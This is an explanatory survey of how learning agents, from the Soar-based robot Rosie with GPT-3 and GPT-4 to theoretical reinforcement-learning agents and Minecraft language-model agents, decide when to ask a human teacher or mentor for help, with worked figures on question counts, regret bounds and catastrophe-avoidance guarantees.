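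Large language models contain much general knowledge about kitchens, and in *Language Models as a Knowledge Source for Cognitive Agents*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2021) proposed that cognitive agents could draw on it. In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022) extended Rosie to do this. When the extended agent lacks a goal, it first queries a language model. It then asks the teacher to confirm the model's proposal, and asks for a full description only if the teacher rejects every proposal.

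### What each source can supply

Before running any experiments, Kirk and colleagues rated the three sources of knowledge that the agent could use.

| | Human teacher | Search | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies goals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Helps choose actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relevance to the agent's situation | Strong | Strong | Uncertain |
| Breadth of knowledge | Strong | Weak | Strong |
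| Correctness | Strong | Strong | Uncertain |
| Cost in human time and effort | High | Low | Low |

The agent can search for a way to reach a goal by simulating sequences of actions it already knows. This takes none of the teacher's time, but the agent needs a goal first. The teacher can supply all the knowledge the agent needs, including goals, but has limited patience. The language model is the only other source of goals, although its answers may not suit a particular robot in a particular kitchen. Kirk and colleagues therefore had the model propose goals and the teacher judge them, and used search to find the actions.

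### From a missing goal to a confirmed one

With all three sources available, the agent learns to tidy a kitchen as follows:

1. The teacher names the task and its subtasks, such as clearing every object off the table.
2. The agent picks an object it can sense, and notes the task, the object and its location.
3. If it doesn't know a goal for that object, it sends a prompt to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and tries to collect three different goals.
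4. It asks the teacher whether the most probable of these goals is correct. If the teacher says no, it proposes the next.
5. If the teacher rejects them all, it asks for a description of the goal.
6. It searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal and carries them out. If the search fails, it asks GPT-3 for an action, which the teacher has to approve, and then asks the teacher for one if necessary.
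7. It learns rules from the result and moves on to the next object.

The prompt begins with an example in which a robot in a mailroom has to deliver a package to Gary. The example states the goal in one plain sentence and then lists the steps. The prompt then gives the name of the new task and describes what the robot can see, such as a plastic bottle on the counter. GPT-3 continues the pattern by writing that the goal is for the bottle to be in the recycling bin. The example makes GPT-3 more likely to write sentences simple enough for Rosie's parser. In a second example, about putting a package in a closet, the robot opens the closet before picking up the package, because a one-armed robot can't open a door while holding something.

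GPT-3 often repeated an answer, so the agent queried it up to ten times and raised the temperature, a setting that makes the output more varied. For a glass in the dish rack, the agent first asked the teacher whether the goal was for the glass to be in the dishwasher and the dishwasher turned on. The teacher said no, so the agent asked whether the glass should be in the cupboard and the cupboard closed, and the teacher said yes.

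The agent rewrites an approved goal as a sentence beginning "If the object is a glass" and interprets it as though the teacher had said it. The language model thus replaces part of the conversation, while Rosie's methods for planning and learning stay the same.

### The first kitchen experiment

Kirk and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated office kitchen. It had to put away 30 objects and leave five doors and drawers closed, which made 35 conditions to meet. One of the experimenters acted as the teacher.

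| Sources the agent used | Conditions met | Teacher's instructions | Yes/no answers among them | Teacher's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 76 | 0 | 757 |
| Teacher and search | 100% | 40 | 0 | 603 |
| Teacher and GPT-3 | 100% | 112 | 88 | 348 |
| Teacher, search and GPT-3 | 100% | 70 | 43 | 360 |
| Search and GPT-3 | 54% | 14 | 0 | 76 |

The last row counts only what the teacher had to say to introduce the task, which was 14 instructions totalling 76 words. Subtracting those 14 from the instruction count in each of the other rows gives the number of answers to the agent's questions.

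Search removed 36 of those answers but only 154 words, because they were short commands such as "Pick up the plastic bottle." The 26 answers that remained were goal descriptions of about 20 words each. Adding GPT-3 halved the number of descriptions to 13, but the teacher also had to answer 43 yes/no questions, and said no to 30 of them. The total number of questions therefore rose from 26 to 56, while the teacher's words fell by 40%. (Kirk and colleagues put the instructions other than yes/no answers at 37, but 70 minus 43 is 27.)

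The word counts also leave out what the teacher had to read or listen to. The two proposals about the glass were each more than 20 words long. If the average was 20, the teacher had to read or hear about 860 words of proposals to save 243 words of instruction. This may still be worthwhile, because judging a sentence is usually easier than composing one, but the experiment didn't measure the teacher's time or effort.

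When the agent used GPT-3's most probable goal without asking the teacher, it met only 54% of the conditions. Some goals included closing a bin that had no lid, which made them impossible. Other goals put empty bottles and cans in the fridge, or pantry items in the cupboard.

### Checking proposals before the teacher sees them

The agent could have caught some of these mistakes itself. It knew which objects it could open and close, so it didn't need to ask a person whether it should close a bin without a lid. In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024) gave the agent a way to use this knowledge, a method called STARS ("Search Tree, Analyze and Repair, and Selection").

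The agent first collects many candidate goals from one prompt. According to the appendix of an earlier version, *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs* (2023), the agent looks for points where GPT-3 gave its chosen word a probability below 90%. It then generates further answers from any alternative word with a probability above 5%.

The agent next simulates using each candidate. It checks whether it can parse the sentence and knows all the words, whether it can see every object the sentence mentions, and whether the objects allow what the goal requires. The goal of having the dish rack in the cabinet fails the last check because the robot can't pick up the rack.

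If a candidate fails, the agent sends it back to GPT-3 with the reason, such as "No. Cannot see a cabinet.", and collects new answers. It then gives the candidates that passed to GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, as a numbered list and asks for the most reasonable one. If a teacher is present, the agent asks the teacher to confirm that goal before using it. If the teacher says no, GPT-4 chooses again from the rest.

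Kirk and colleagues tested STARS on three tasks: tidying a kitchen with 35 objects, putting away 15 groceries, and clearing 12 objects off an office desk. The table gives the share of conditions that the agent met without any judgement from the teacher.

| Method | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, with a prompt template alone | 52.5% | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| Many candidates | 50.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
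| Many candidates, simulation and repair | 77.5% | 77.8% | 64.3% |
| Full STARS, with selection by GPT-4 | 77.5% | 94.4% | 92.9% |

Collecting more candidates did not help by itself, and in the office it made things worse. Much of the improvement came from simulating and repairing the candidates. More than 70% of GPT-3's answers for the kitchen and 85% for the office were unusable. The agent used its knowledge of its own vocabulary, surroundings and arm to reject them.

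The tasks were small, so the percentages can make the differences look more precise than they are. The 94.4% for groceries is 17 conditions out of 18, and the 92.9% for the office is 13 out of 14. Kirk and colleagues repeated the full STARS runs ten times, and the results varied by only about two percentage points, but they ran the other versions once each.

The checking also required much more computation. With a teacher present, the kitchen task used about 138,000 tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), compared with 42,000 under the earlier method.

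### Easier questions, but not fewer

With a teacher to confirm the goals, the agent completed all three tasks under both methods, but the teacher had to say much less with STARS. Every object needed either one accepted proposal or one description, so readers can calculate the number of answers of each kind from the published totals and acceptance rates.

| | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
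| Teacher's words, earlier method | 403 | 92 | 184 |
| Teacher's words, STARS | 127 | 44 | 60 |
| Goal descriptions, earlier method | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Goal descriptions, STARS | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Yes/no answers, earlier method | 64 | 21 | 28 |
| Yes/no answers, STARS | 51 | 16 | 15 |

With STARS, the teacher answered 83 questions across the three tasks, and 82 of the answers were a single word. An agent without a language model would have asked for one goal description per object, or 62 in all. At about 20 words each, these would have taken the teacher about 1,240 words. The language model therefore made the questions easier to answer, although there were more of them.

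When the teacher asked for each task a second time, the agent completed it from a single two-word instruction, such as "Tidy kitchen". It used the rules it had learned through chunking, without querying the language model or asking any questions. The second run repeated the same task in the same setting, so it doesn't show how many questions the agent would ask in someone else's kitchen.

### What only the teacher knows

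In the kitchen, every goal the agent used with STARS was at least reasonable, but without the teacher the agent still left 9 of 40 conditions unmet. The experimenters had decided that mugs in the dish rack were clean and belonged in the cupboard, while mugs on the counter were dirty and belonged in the sink or dishwasher. The agent couldn't see whether a mug was dirty, and GPT-4 had no information about what the people in this office assumed.

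Some gaps in the robot's knowledge would remain even if it could see perfectly. *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents* (Kirk, Wray and Laird, 2023) gives the example of a can of beans, which some households keep in a cupboard and others in a pantry. A language model can rule out the sink, but the choice between cupboard and pantry depends on the household.

An agent that asks only at an impasse can miss its teacher's preferences. Not knowing where the beans go causes an impasse, but a reasonable goal from the language model resolves it, and nothing in the architecture then stops the agent from putting the beans in the wrong place. Kirk, Wray and Laird say the agent has to anticipate when it needs to ask about preferences. In the STARS experiments, it did this in the simplest way, by asking the teacher to confirm every new goal.

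Most of these questions turned out to be unnecessary. When the agent was putting away groceries, the teacher approved 15 of its 16 proposals, so only one answer changed what it did. It asked about all of them because it couldn't tell in advance which one was wrong.

An agent can ask for fewer confirmations if it learns preferences that cover many objects at once. In a further kitchen test, Kirk and colleagues told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table or counter were dirty, that bottles and cans were empty, and that non-perishable food belonged in the pantry. With these assumptions, the agent met 92.5% of the conditions without a teacher, up from 77.5%, a gain of six conditions. However, the researchers added the assumptions after analysing the agent's mistakes, and a new user might not know which ones to state. Kirk and colleagues also mention TidyBot, a robot system in which a language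 model instead summarises a few of the person's answers into general preferences.

The results with GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest. Current language models are far more capable and would probably make fewer unusable proposals, and those that accept images might notice that a can is empty or a bin has no lid. But someone would still have to tell the model where a particular household keeps its beans, or let it look in the cupboards.

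### Other ways to combine Soar with a language model

Kirk, Wray and Laird describe three designs, one of which is to query the model when the agent needs knowledge. In another, a separate program collects knowledge from the model in advance and stores it in a database for the agent to consult. They preferred direct queries because the agent can identify exactly what knowledge it lacks and describe its situation in the prompt, whereas no one can predict everything the database should contain.

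In the third design, a language model writes knowledge directly into the agent's memory. *NL2GenSym* does this and immediately runs each new rule in Soar to check whether it works. This could prevent some impasses, but the rules can only be as complete as the plain-English description they come from.

Other systems ask only a language model. *CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Soar agent that recommends films and local businesses. When it can't choose between candidates, it sends the reason for the impasse and the user's history to the language model DeepSeek-V3. If the model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the user likes cyberpunk, the agent turns this explanation into a rule that selects any candidate in a genre the user prefers.

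As the agent gained experience, it called the language model less often, until the rate of calls levelled off at a low value. When the researchers turned chunking off, the rate stayed high. Rosie's teachers saw the same fall in the number of questions it asked them.

CogRec was also slightly more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 alone. On a standard set of film ratings, it put the right film among its top ten suggestions 31% of the time, compared with 29% for DeepSeek-V3. But no person confirms an answer before it becomes a permanent rule. A wrong rule does little harm when the system is recommending films, but a household robot might apply one every day until someone noticed.

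In *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* (2026), a language model takes over the teacher's role more completely. The learner, whose design is loosely based on ACT-R, is a smaller language model with a store of knowledge written in plain English. When the learner fails to solve a problem, the teaching model receives a record of the attempt and the full contents of the store, then edits the store directly. The learner doesn't have to ask a question or even recognise that it lacks something. A human teacher would struggle to do this because they would have to read the learner's whole memory after a failure.

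### Proposals for robots with all three

Researchers connected with the Soar project still want a human in the loop. In *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) propose a robot with a Soar agent at its centre that can ask either a person or a language model for help. In a longer paper, *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), they imagine the robot as a private chef. It would ask for help at an impasse and learn from the answer, gradually needing less help.

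Lindes and Skiker also propose using the language model to translate ordinary speech into simple commands or a formal notation for the Soar agent. Rosie could parse only certain kinds of sentence, so its teachers had to learn how to talk to it. With the translation, teachers could answer the robot's questions in their own words.

Lindes and Skiker tested parts of the idea with the versions of ChatGPT available in mid-2025. In one test, they gave it a list of the objects in a simulated kitchen and their neighbours, and asked it to identify ten cabinets and drawers from phrases such as "the middle drawer next to the dishwasher". With each of eight versions of the prompt, ChatGPT got between six and eight of the ten right. They suggest having the language model turn the phrase into logical operations, which the Soar agent would then use to find the object.

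Another test used ChatGPT to choose where to store various objects. It sensibly chose a drawer for a fork, but listed all nine drawers. It also chose the fridge for potatoes. Lindes and Skiker suggest three ways the robot could handle such answers. It could check its episodic memory for where it has found the object before, ask the person to confirm, or go ahead and let the person interrupt if it is wrong. The last option would eliminate the question, but someone would have to watch the robot.

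The third test was to translate a recipe for scrambled eggs into commands the robot might understand. It took three attempts to get a usable list. None of the permitted commands was for adding an ingredient, so the final version has the robot pick up the salt and then "Put down salt in bowl." A person would know to add a pinch, but a robot following the command literally might put the whole salt shaker in with the eggs.

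These were separate tests of ChatGPT, with no robot acting on the answers. Lindes and Skiker say that there is no full implementation yet, though they plan to build one in simulation, and that little work has gone into connecting the language model to their newest Soar agent. There seems to be no published trial of a Soar robot that combines a human teacher with a language model from 2026, so it is unknown how many of the 82 yes/no questions a current model would make unnecessary.

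## Rules that make questions rarer over time, and what they guarantee

Kirk and colleagues' agent asked its teacher to confirm every new goal because it couldn't identify the doubtful ones. Machine-learning researchers have studied how an agent can ask less often without skipping important questions, and they have proved performance guarantees for some methods.

### Learning, thresholds and timetables

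An agent's questions can become rarer in three ways. It can learn from the answers and so get stuck less often. It can measure its uncertainty and ask only when this is above a threshold. Or its designers can limit the questions directly, with a budget or with a schedule that makes the agent less likely to ask over time.

Instructo-Soar and Rosie rely on learning to reduce their questions, with no set schedule for asking less. Rosie asked fewer questions as it learned more words, but it would still ask about a new word in the teacher's thousandth command, just as it did at the start.

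As an illustration of a timetable, suppose that an agent asks with probability 10/t at step t, and always asks during the first ten steps. The expected number of questions in T steps is then:

10 + 10 × (1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/T)

This comes to about 56 questions in the first 1,000 steps and 79 in the first 10,000. The total keeps growing forever, but the question rate approaches zero.

The teacher can plan around such a timetable, but it doesn't depend on what is happening. If a new danger appears at step 5,000, the agent has a 0.2% chance of asking about it at that step. Even if the danger lasts for 100 steps, the chance of a question is only about 18%. An agent that asks at every impasse it detects would ask immediately if the danger caused an impasse. An agent following the timetable also wastes questions early on, because it asks at step 10 even if it already knows what to do.

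### Admitting ignorance instead of guessing

A threshold helps only if the agent can tell what it doesn't know. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a strict standard for this. For each input, the learner must either answer or say "I don't know", and the inputs may be as difficult as possible. Its answers must be correct to within a set margin, and a single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. The probability of a failed run must stay below a set limit. When the learner says "I don't know", it observes the correct output, sometimes with random noise. The number of times it says this must also stay within a fixed limit, however long the run.

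The simplest case is a finite set of hypotheses, one of which is true, with no noise. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits what it has seen so far. If they all agree about a new input, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it says "I don't know" and observes the correct answer, which rules out at least one hypothesis. A learner that starts with |H| hypotheses can say "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times, because after that many it has only the true hypothesis left.

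Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another keeps the peace. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker, but the owner doesn't know who they are. With three patrons, Ann, Ben and Cal, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner can say "I don't know" at most five times. If Cal is the instigator and Ben the peacemaker, a run might go like this:

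| Who is in the bar | Pairs still possible | Learner's answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben and Cal | 6 | No fight | No fight |
| Ann and Ben | 6 | I don't know | No fight |
| Ann | 4 | I don't know | No fight |
| Ann and Cal | 3 | I don't know | Fight |
| Ben and Cal | 1 | No fight | No fight |

The learner could answer on the first night because the peacemaker had to be there, whoever it was. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the learner outputs "I don't know" at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group separately might need to output it 1,024 times.

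Disagreement between hypotheses is much like a tie impasse in Soar, because in both cases the learner's knowledge doesn't determine the answer. But a Soar agent can also have a rule that picks the wrong answer, and then it doesn't ask. Li and colleagues show that a guess can also hide a gap in the agent's knowledge. In their example, an agent has to find the cheapest of three routes, and the cost of each stretch of road depends on a few unknown numbers. The agent takes the middle route first, which costs 13. A standard estimation method then finds numbers that fit everything the agent has seen and put the other two routes at 14. The agent therefore keeps taking the middle route and never discovers that the top one costs 12.

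A learner that meets the stricter standard works out which costs follow from its observations. The bottom route must cost 14, but the top route could cost anything, so the learner tries the top route next.

A learner that never guesses can need to ask far more questions. Suppose it has to find out which of n yes/no features an object must have to belong to a category. A learner that is allowed to guess can do this with at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that never guesses may have to say "I don't know" a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2). With 20 features, the first makes at most 21 mistakes and the second may have to say "I don't know" about 1,000 times.

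Noise adds to the number as well. To estimate how often a biased coin comes up heads, to within ε and with a chance of failure of at most δ, the bound is:

(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

With 185 coin flips, the learner can estimate the probability of heads to within 0.1, with at most a 5% chance of failure. If it could observe the probability directly, without noise, it would need only one observation.

### Asking in proportion to doubt

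When mistakes are tolerable, a learner can use selective sampling, in which it always gives an answer but asks for the correct one only some of the time. For a yes/no question, the learner computes a score and answers yes if it is positive and no if it is negative. The score's distance from zero, called the margin, indicates the learner's confidence. In a version that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues analysed in 2006, the learner asks with probability b / (b + margin), where b is a constant the designer chooses. With b set to 1, it always asks at a margin of 0, half the time at 1, and 10% of the time at 9.

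As the learner gains experience, its margins tend to grow and its questions become rarer. The chance of asking never reaches zero, so the learner still occasionally checks an answer it is confident about, which it would never do with a fixed threshold.

Selective sampling limits the expected numbers of mistakes and questions. It doesn't meet Li and colleagues' standard, under which the learner must almost never be wrong, and they left open whether it could be adapted to do so.

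*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations which action to take in each situation. The robot acts alone if its confidence in its choice is above a threshold, and otherwise asks the teacher to demonstrate. It needed fewer demonstrations this way than when the teacher decided when to give them. The teacher can also correct the robot after a mistake, which helps when the robot was confident but wrong.

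*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) adds a budget for the human's time. The robot asks for help in situations that are novel or risky, and the budget determines how novel or risky they have to be. If the budget were 5%, for example, a designer could set the threshold so that the robot would have asked in only the most novel or risky 5% of recent situations.

This uses the teacher's time better than a timetable does, because the robot asks in the situations where it is most likely to need help. But the right budget depends on how often the robot needs help, which the designer may not know. If the robot can't cope with 20% of situations and its budget covers 5%, it has to act without help in at least three quarters of them. A designer who knows how serious errors would be could instead set the threshold by weighing them against the teacher's time.

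### When a mistake can't be undone

Most theories of learning assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, which makes it reasonable to try everything and see what works. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example where this assumption fails. In one world, action A earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action B leads to what Kosoy calls a trap, a state that the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing. In another world, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out safely, so no method of learning does well in both.

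Theorists measure such failures by regret, the gap between what the agent earns and what a better policy would have earned. Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy. An agent in a trap adds to its regret at every step, while an agent that learns successfully has an average regret per step that shrinks towards zero.

To avoid traps, Kosoy lets the agent delegate. A teacher, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, chooses the action, and the agent observes the choice and its result. The theorem has these assumptions:

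- There are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses.
- Each hypothesis specifies both how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and one of them is true.
- The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- In every state, the advisor has more than some fixed chance of taking an action that is best in the long term.

The advisor doesn't have to be good at the task. If the world has no traps, even an advisor who acts at random can qualify.

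The agent draws a hypothesis at random, favoring more probable ones, and follows the best policy for it over a set period. It takes each action only if, under every hypothesis it hasn't yet discarded, the advisor might take that action too. Otherwise, it delegates.

The results depend on the discount factor γ, which sets how much the agent values future rewards. The agent plans roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. As γ approaches 1, the bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations over the agent's whole life typically grows no faster than (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Planning a million steps ahead instead of 100 makes the bound on average regret a tenth as large and the bound on delegations only ten times as large.

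But the bound on regret also grows slightly faster than the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses. With 100 times as many hypotheses, the bound is more than 1,000 times as large, so the guarantee is of little use unless the list of hypotheses is short or the agent plans very far ahead.

### Pessimism about the unknown

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) can start with an infinite set of world models, such as all those that a computer program could simulate. It assigns each model a probability, then selects the most probable ones until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome across the selected models.

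To decide whether to let its teacher (the "mentor") act, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst case is zero.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the sets of models include the real world and the real mentor, and that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that its chance of asking falls to zero. They don't show how long either takes.

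Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. It covers any event that the agent's world models are complex enough to detect, and the designers don't have to know what the event is or how to define it. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least:

1 − (1 − β) / w

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until the event happens, any evidence against this model also counts against the true one. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps this model among those it considers, and any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either does something else or defers to the mentor.

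The guarantee requires extreme pessimism when w is small. If w is one in a million, setting β to 95% guarantees nothing, because (1 − β) / w is 50,000. A 99% guarantee would require a β of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long period at the start, so that the agent assigns much more probability to the true world by the time it acts on its own. They also acknowledge that the agent's calculations are feasible only with very simple sets of models.

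A pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, produce similar caution more simply by combining a threshold with a timetable. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially considers a large negative reward, −L, possible. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over for that step.

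The agent also calls a mentor at random with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so that it can learn from what the mentor does. At step 5,000, this probability is about 6%. But if a situation is so unfamiliar that the agent's expected value falls below the threshold, a mentor takes over immediately.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. They also prove that if a sufficiently short computer program could recognise a kind of event, the agent's own policy never causes that kind of event before a mentor has.

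The mentors' workload falls slowly. Each random call lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, because the mentor's approach may take time to show results. The table shows the resulting workload for a discount factor of 0.99, counting only the random calls.

| Step | Chance of a random call at a step when the agent is in control | Length of the call | Share of the time that a mentor is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
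| 1,000 | 10% | 115 steps | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |

The share of time a mentor is in control approaches zero, as the theory requires. But if each step took a second, it would still be a quarter after more than 30 years.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Tracking the probabilities of many possible worlds usually takes too much computation for a real agent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, rely on similarity between situations instead. In their model, the agent sees an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these chances. The agent never sees the chances and learns only from the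 mentor's answers.

The main assumption, called local generalisation, is that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also right for a 3.1 mm spot.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and his co-authors prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose question rate falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next.

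Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 sections, that the risky action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average, and that the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If half of those guesses are wrong, it takes the risky action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. If the designers allow more questions, some larger number of sections has the same effect, as long as the question rate still falls to zero.

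The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes did no lasting harm. (Formally, the condition limits how many arbitrary patterns of answers the policies in the set can produce, and sometimes also requires that the inputs not be too concentrated.) The agent keeps a weighted collection of candidate policies and keeps mistakes rare by occasionally asking a question at random to see which candidates match the mentor. To keep each mistake small, it also asks whenever the present situation is too far from every recorded one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

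With this method, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the number of steps grows, and its question rate falls to zero.

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might not get much done, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in worlds where an action can permanently change which situations come next. The paper proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and its question rate falls to zero, even when there are infinitely many possible situations and the agent can't start again.

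The number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The bound on questions in T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows the share of steps on which this bound would allow a question, ignoring constant factors.

| Dimensions | After 1 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
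| 100 | 93% | 90% |

A robot with a camera may need far more than 100 dimensions, so the theorem allows it to ask at almost every step. These are upper limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent examples at the start, so it doesn't have to cover every kind of situation by asking.

### What the guarantees need from the teacher

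The theorems make different demands on the teacher and on what the agent knows at the start.

| Theorem | What the agent needs at the start | What the teacher must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes a best action |
| Cohen and Hutter | Sets of world models and mentor models that include the real ones | Follows a policy in the set, and never causes the events that the designers fear |
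| Ebtekar and Cohen | A set of world models that includes the real one | Never causes those events, if there is one mentor; the same goes for every mentor if there are several |
| Plaut and colleagues (2024) and the 2025 extension | A learnable set of policies that includes the mentor's, and an exact way to measure similarity | Follows a fixed policy that is safe enough to be worth matching |

In most of these results, the agent is only about as safe as its teacher. A teacher with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 10,000 steps. An agent that matched this teacher perfectly would have no regret but would still probably cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say it may be better to avoid applications for which no almost perfectly safe teacher exists.

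Cohen and Hutter's agent needs a mentor who acts safely, but the mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger. A supervisor who watches and intervenes has to spot the problem in time. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to notice that a sequence of actions is leading to disaster, even if they would never carry out such a complicated sequence themselves.

Teachers also make mistakes, which can prevent learning. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) concerns agents that learn from people's judgements about which of two attempts is better. If the total error in these judgements can grow in proportion to the number of attempts, no method can guarantee that the agent's average regret will shrink to zero. The guarantee requires errors to become rarer or smaller over time. A mentor's demonstrations are a different kind of feedback,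 but a mentor who is wrong 5% of the time and never improves would probably cause similar trouble.

The theorems about mentors also assume that someone answers every question immediately. Rosie could search for a missing object by itself if its teacher had no answer, but the agent in these theorems may have no safe alternative to the mentor's answer.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no teacher. At each step, the agent can either follow a policy that works in familiar situations or abstain. Abstaining is always safe, but the agent earns no reward and learns nothing. The reward for acting can be arbitrarily negative, but it changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

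An agent that acts on its first step, however strange the situation, can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, even a cautious agent can't safely find out whether acting is worthwhile, so no method can guarantee that its average regret will shrink to zero. If situations come at random from a fixed distribution, a cautious agent can succeed by acting only within a trusted region around what it knows and stopping wherever the evidence shows that acting does harm.

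This depends on the agent being able to stop and wait safely. A robot tidying a kitchen usually can, but a car in fast traffic can't.

### A world that the agent can describe

The guarantees also fail if the agent's starting assumptions leave out the truth. Suppose the bar has two instigators, Ann and Cal, and Ben is the peacemaker. No pair in the learner's list matches this. If Cal comes in alone and a fight breaks out, the learner concludes that Cal is the only instigator. When Ann later comes in alone, it confidently predicts a quiet evening. When the truth is missing from the set, Li and colleagues still require the limit on "I don't know" to hold, but they don't require the answers to be right.

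Cohen and Hutter reduce this problem by using a set of models so large that it very likely includes a true model of the world, but the size of the set is also why their agent needs so much computation. Kosoy's agent has a manageable list of hypotheses, but its designers have to be sure that the true one is on the list.

The agents that Plaut and his co-authors describe don't need a model of the world, but they must measure exactly how similar two situations are. If a harmless berry and a poisonous one look alike to the agent, it will treat the poisonous one as familiar and won't ask. The 2025 paper compares this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which no one yet knows how to build.

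Robo-Soar missed a difference of this kind when it treated triangular blocks like cubes. If it had stopped asking questions, its learning would have looked successful even though its grasps kept failing.

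## How language-model agents decide to ask

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or moving a robot's arm, and receives the result of each before choosing the next. These agents seldom have the list of possible worlds or the exact measure of similarity that the theorems about asking require. They also have nothing quite like the impasse that stops a Soar agent when its rules fail to settle on an operator. A language model can always produce more text, even with no good basis for it, so designers who want the agent to ask have to give it some other signal to stop.

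Fan and Lan trace this difference in detail in their review of work up to July 2026. In Soar, diagnosis, recovery and learning all follow from the impasse, while language-model agents use separate components for these jobs. For example, if a coding agent's command fails, one component may classify the error, the model may write a fix, the surrounding program runs it, and a memory component may save a note.

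Fan and Lan warn that in this arrangement the fix can change things before anyone has checked the diagnosis, and the note can leave out the conditions that made the fix right. Researchers have built good versions of the separate parts, but an agent can have all of them and still never ask a person anything. PALADIN matches types of tool error to recovery actions, Shepherd lets an agent try something on a branch and undo it, and Reflexion uses past failures to change later attempts.

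### Counting failures

A run of failures is one simple signal that an agent needs help. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, built an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. A language model divides a task such as making a stone pickaxe into sub-tasks, and a second program carries them out with only the screen image as input. A sub-task fails if it takes more than a set number of steps. The agent first tries to correct itself, and asks a human expert once it has failed more than three times in a row.

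The counter shows that the agent is stuck but not what it lacks. It may be hitting stone with its bare hands, which never works in Minecraft, or searching the surface for stone when it should dig. Another language model therefore questions the expert and turns the answers into a plan. Wang and colleagues trained this model by reinforcement learning on general questions that take several steps to answer. They left Minecraft out of the training so that the model would learn how to use an expert rather than facts about the game.

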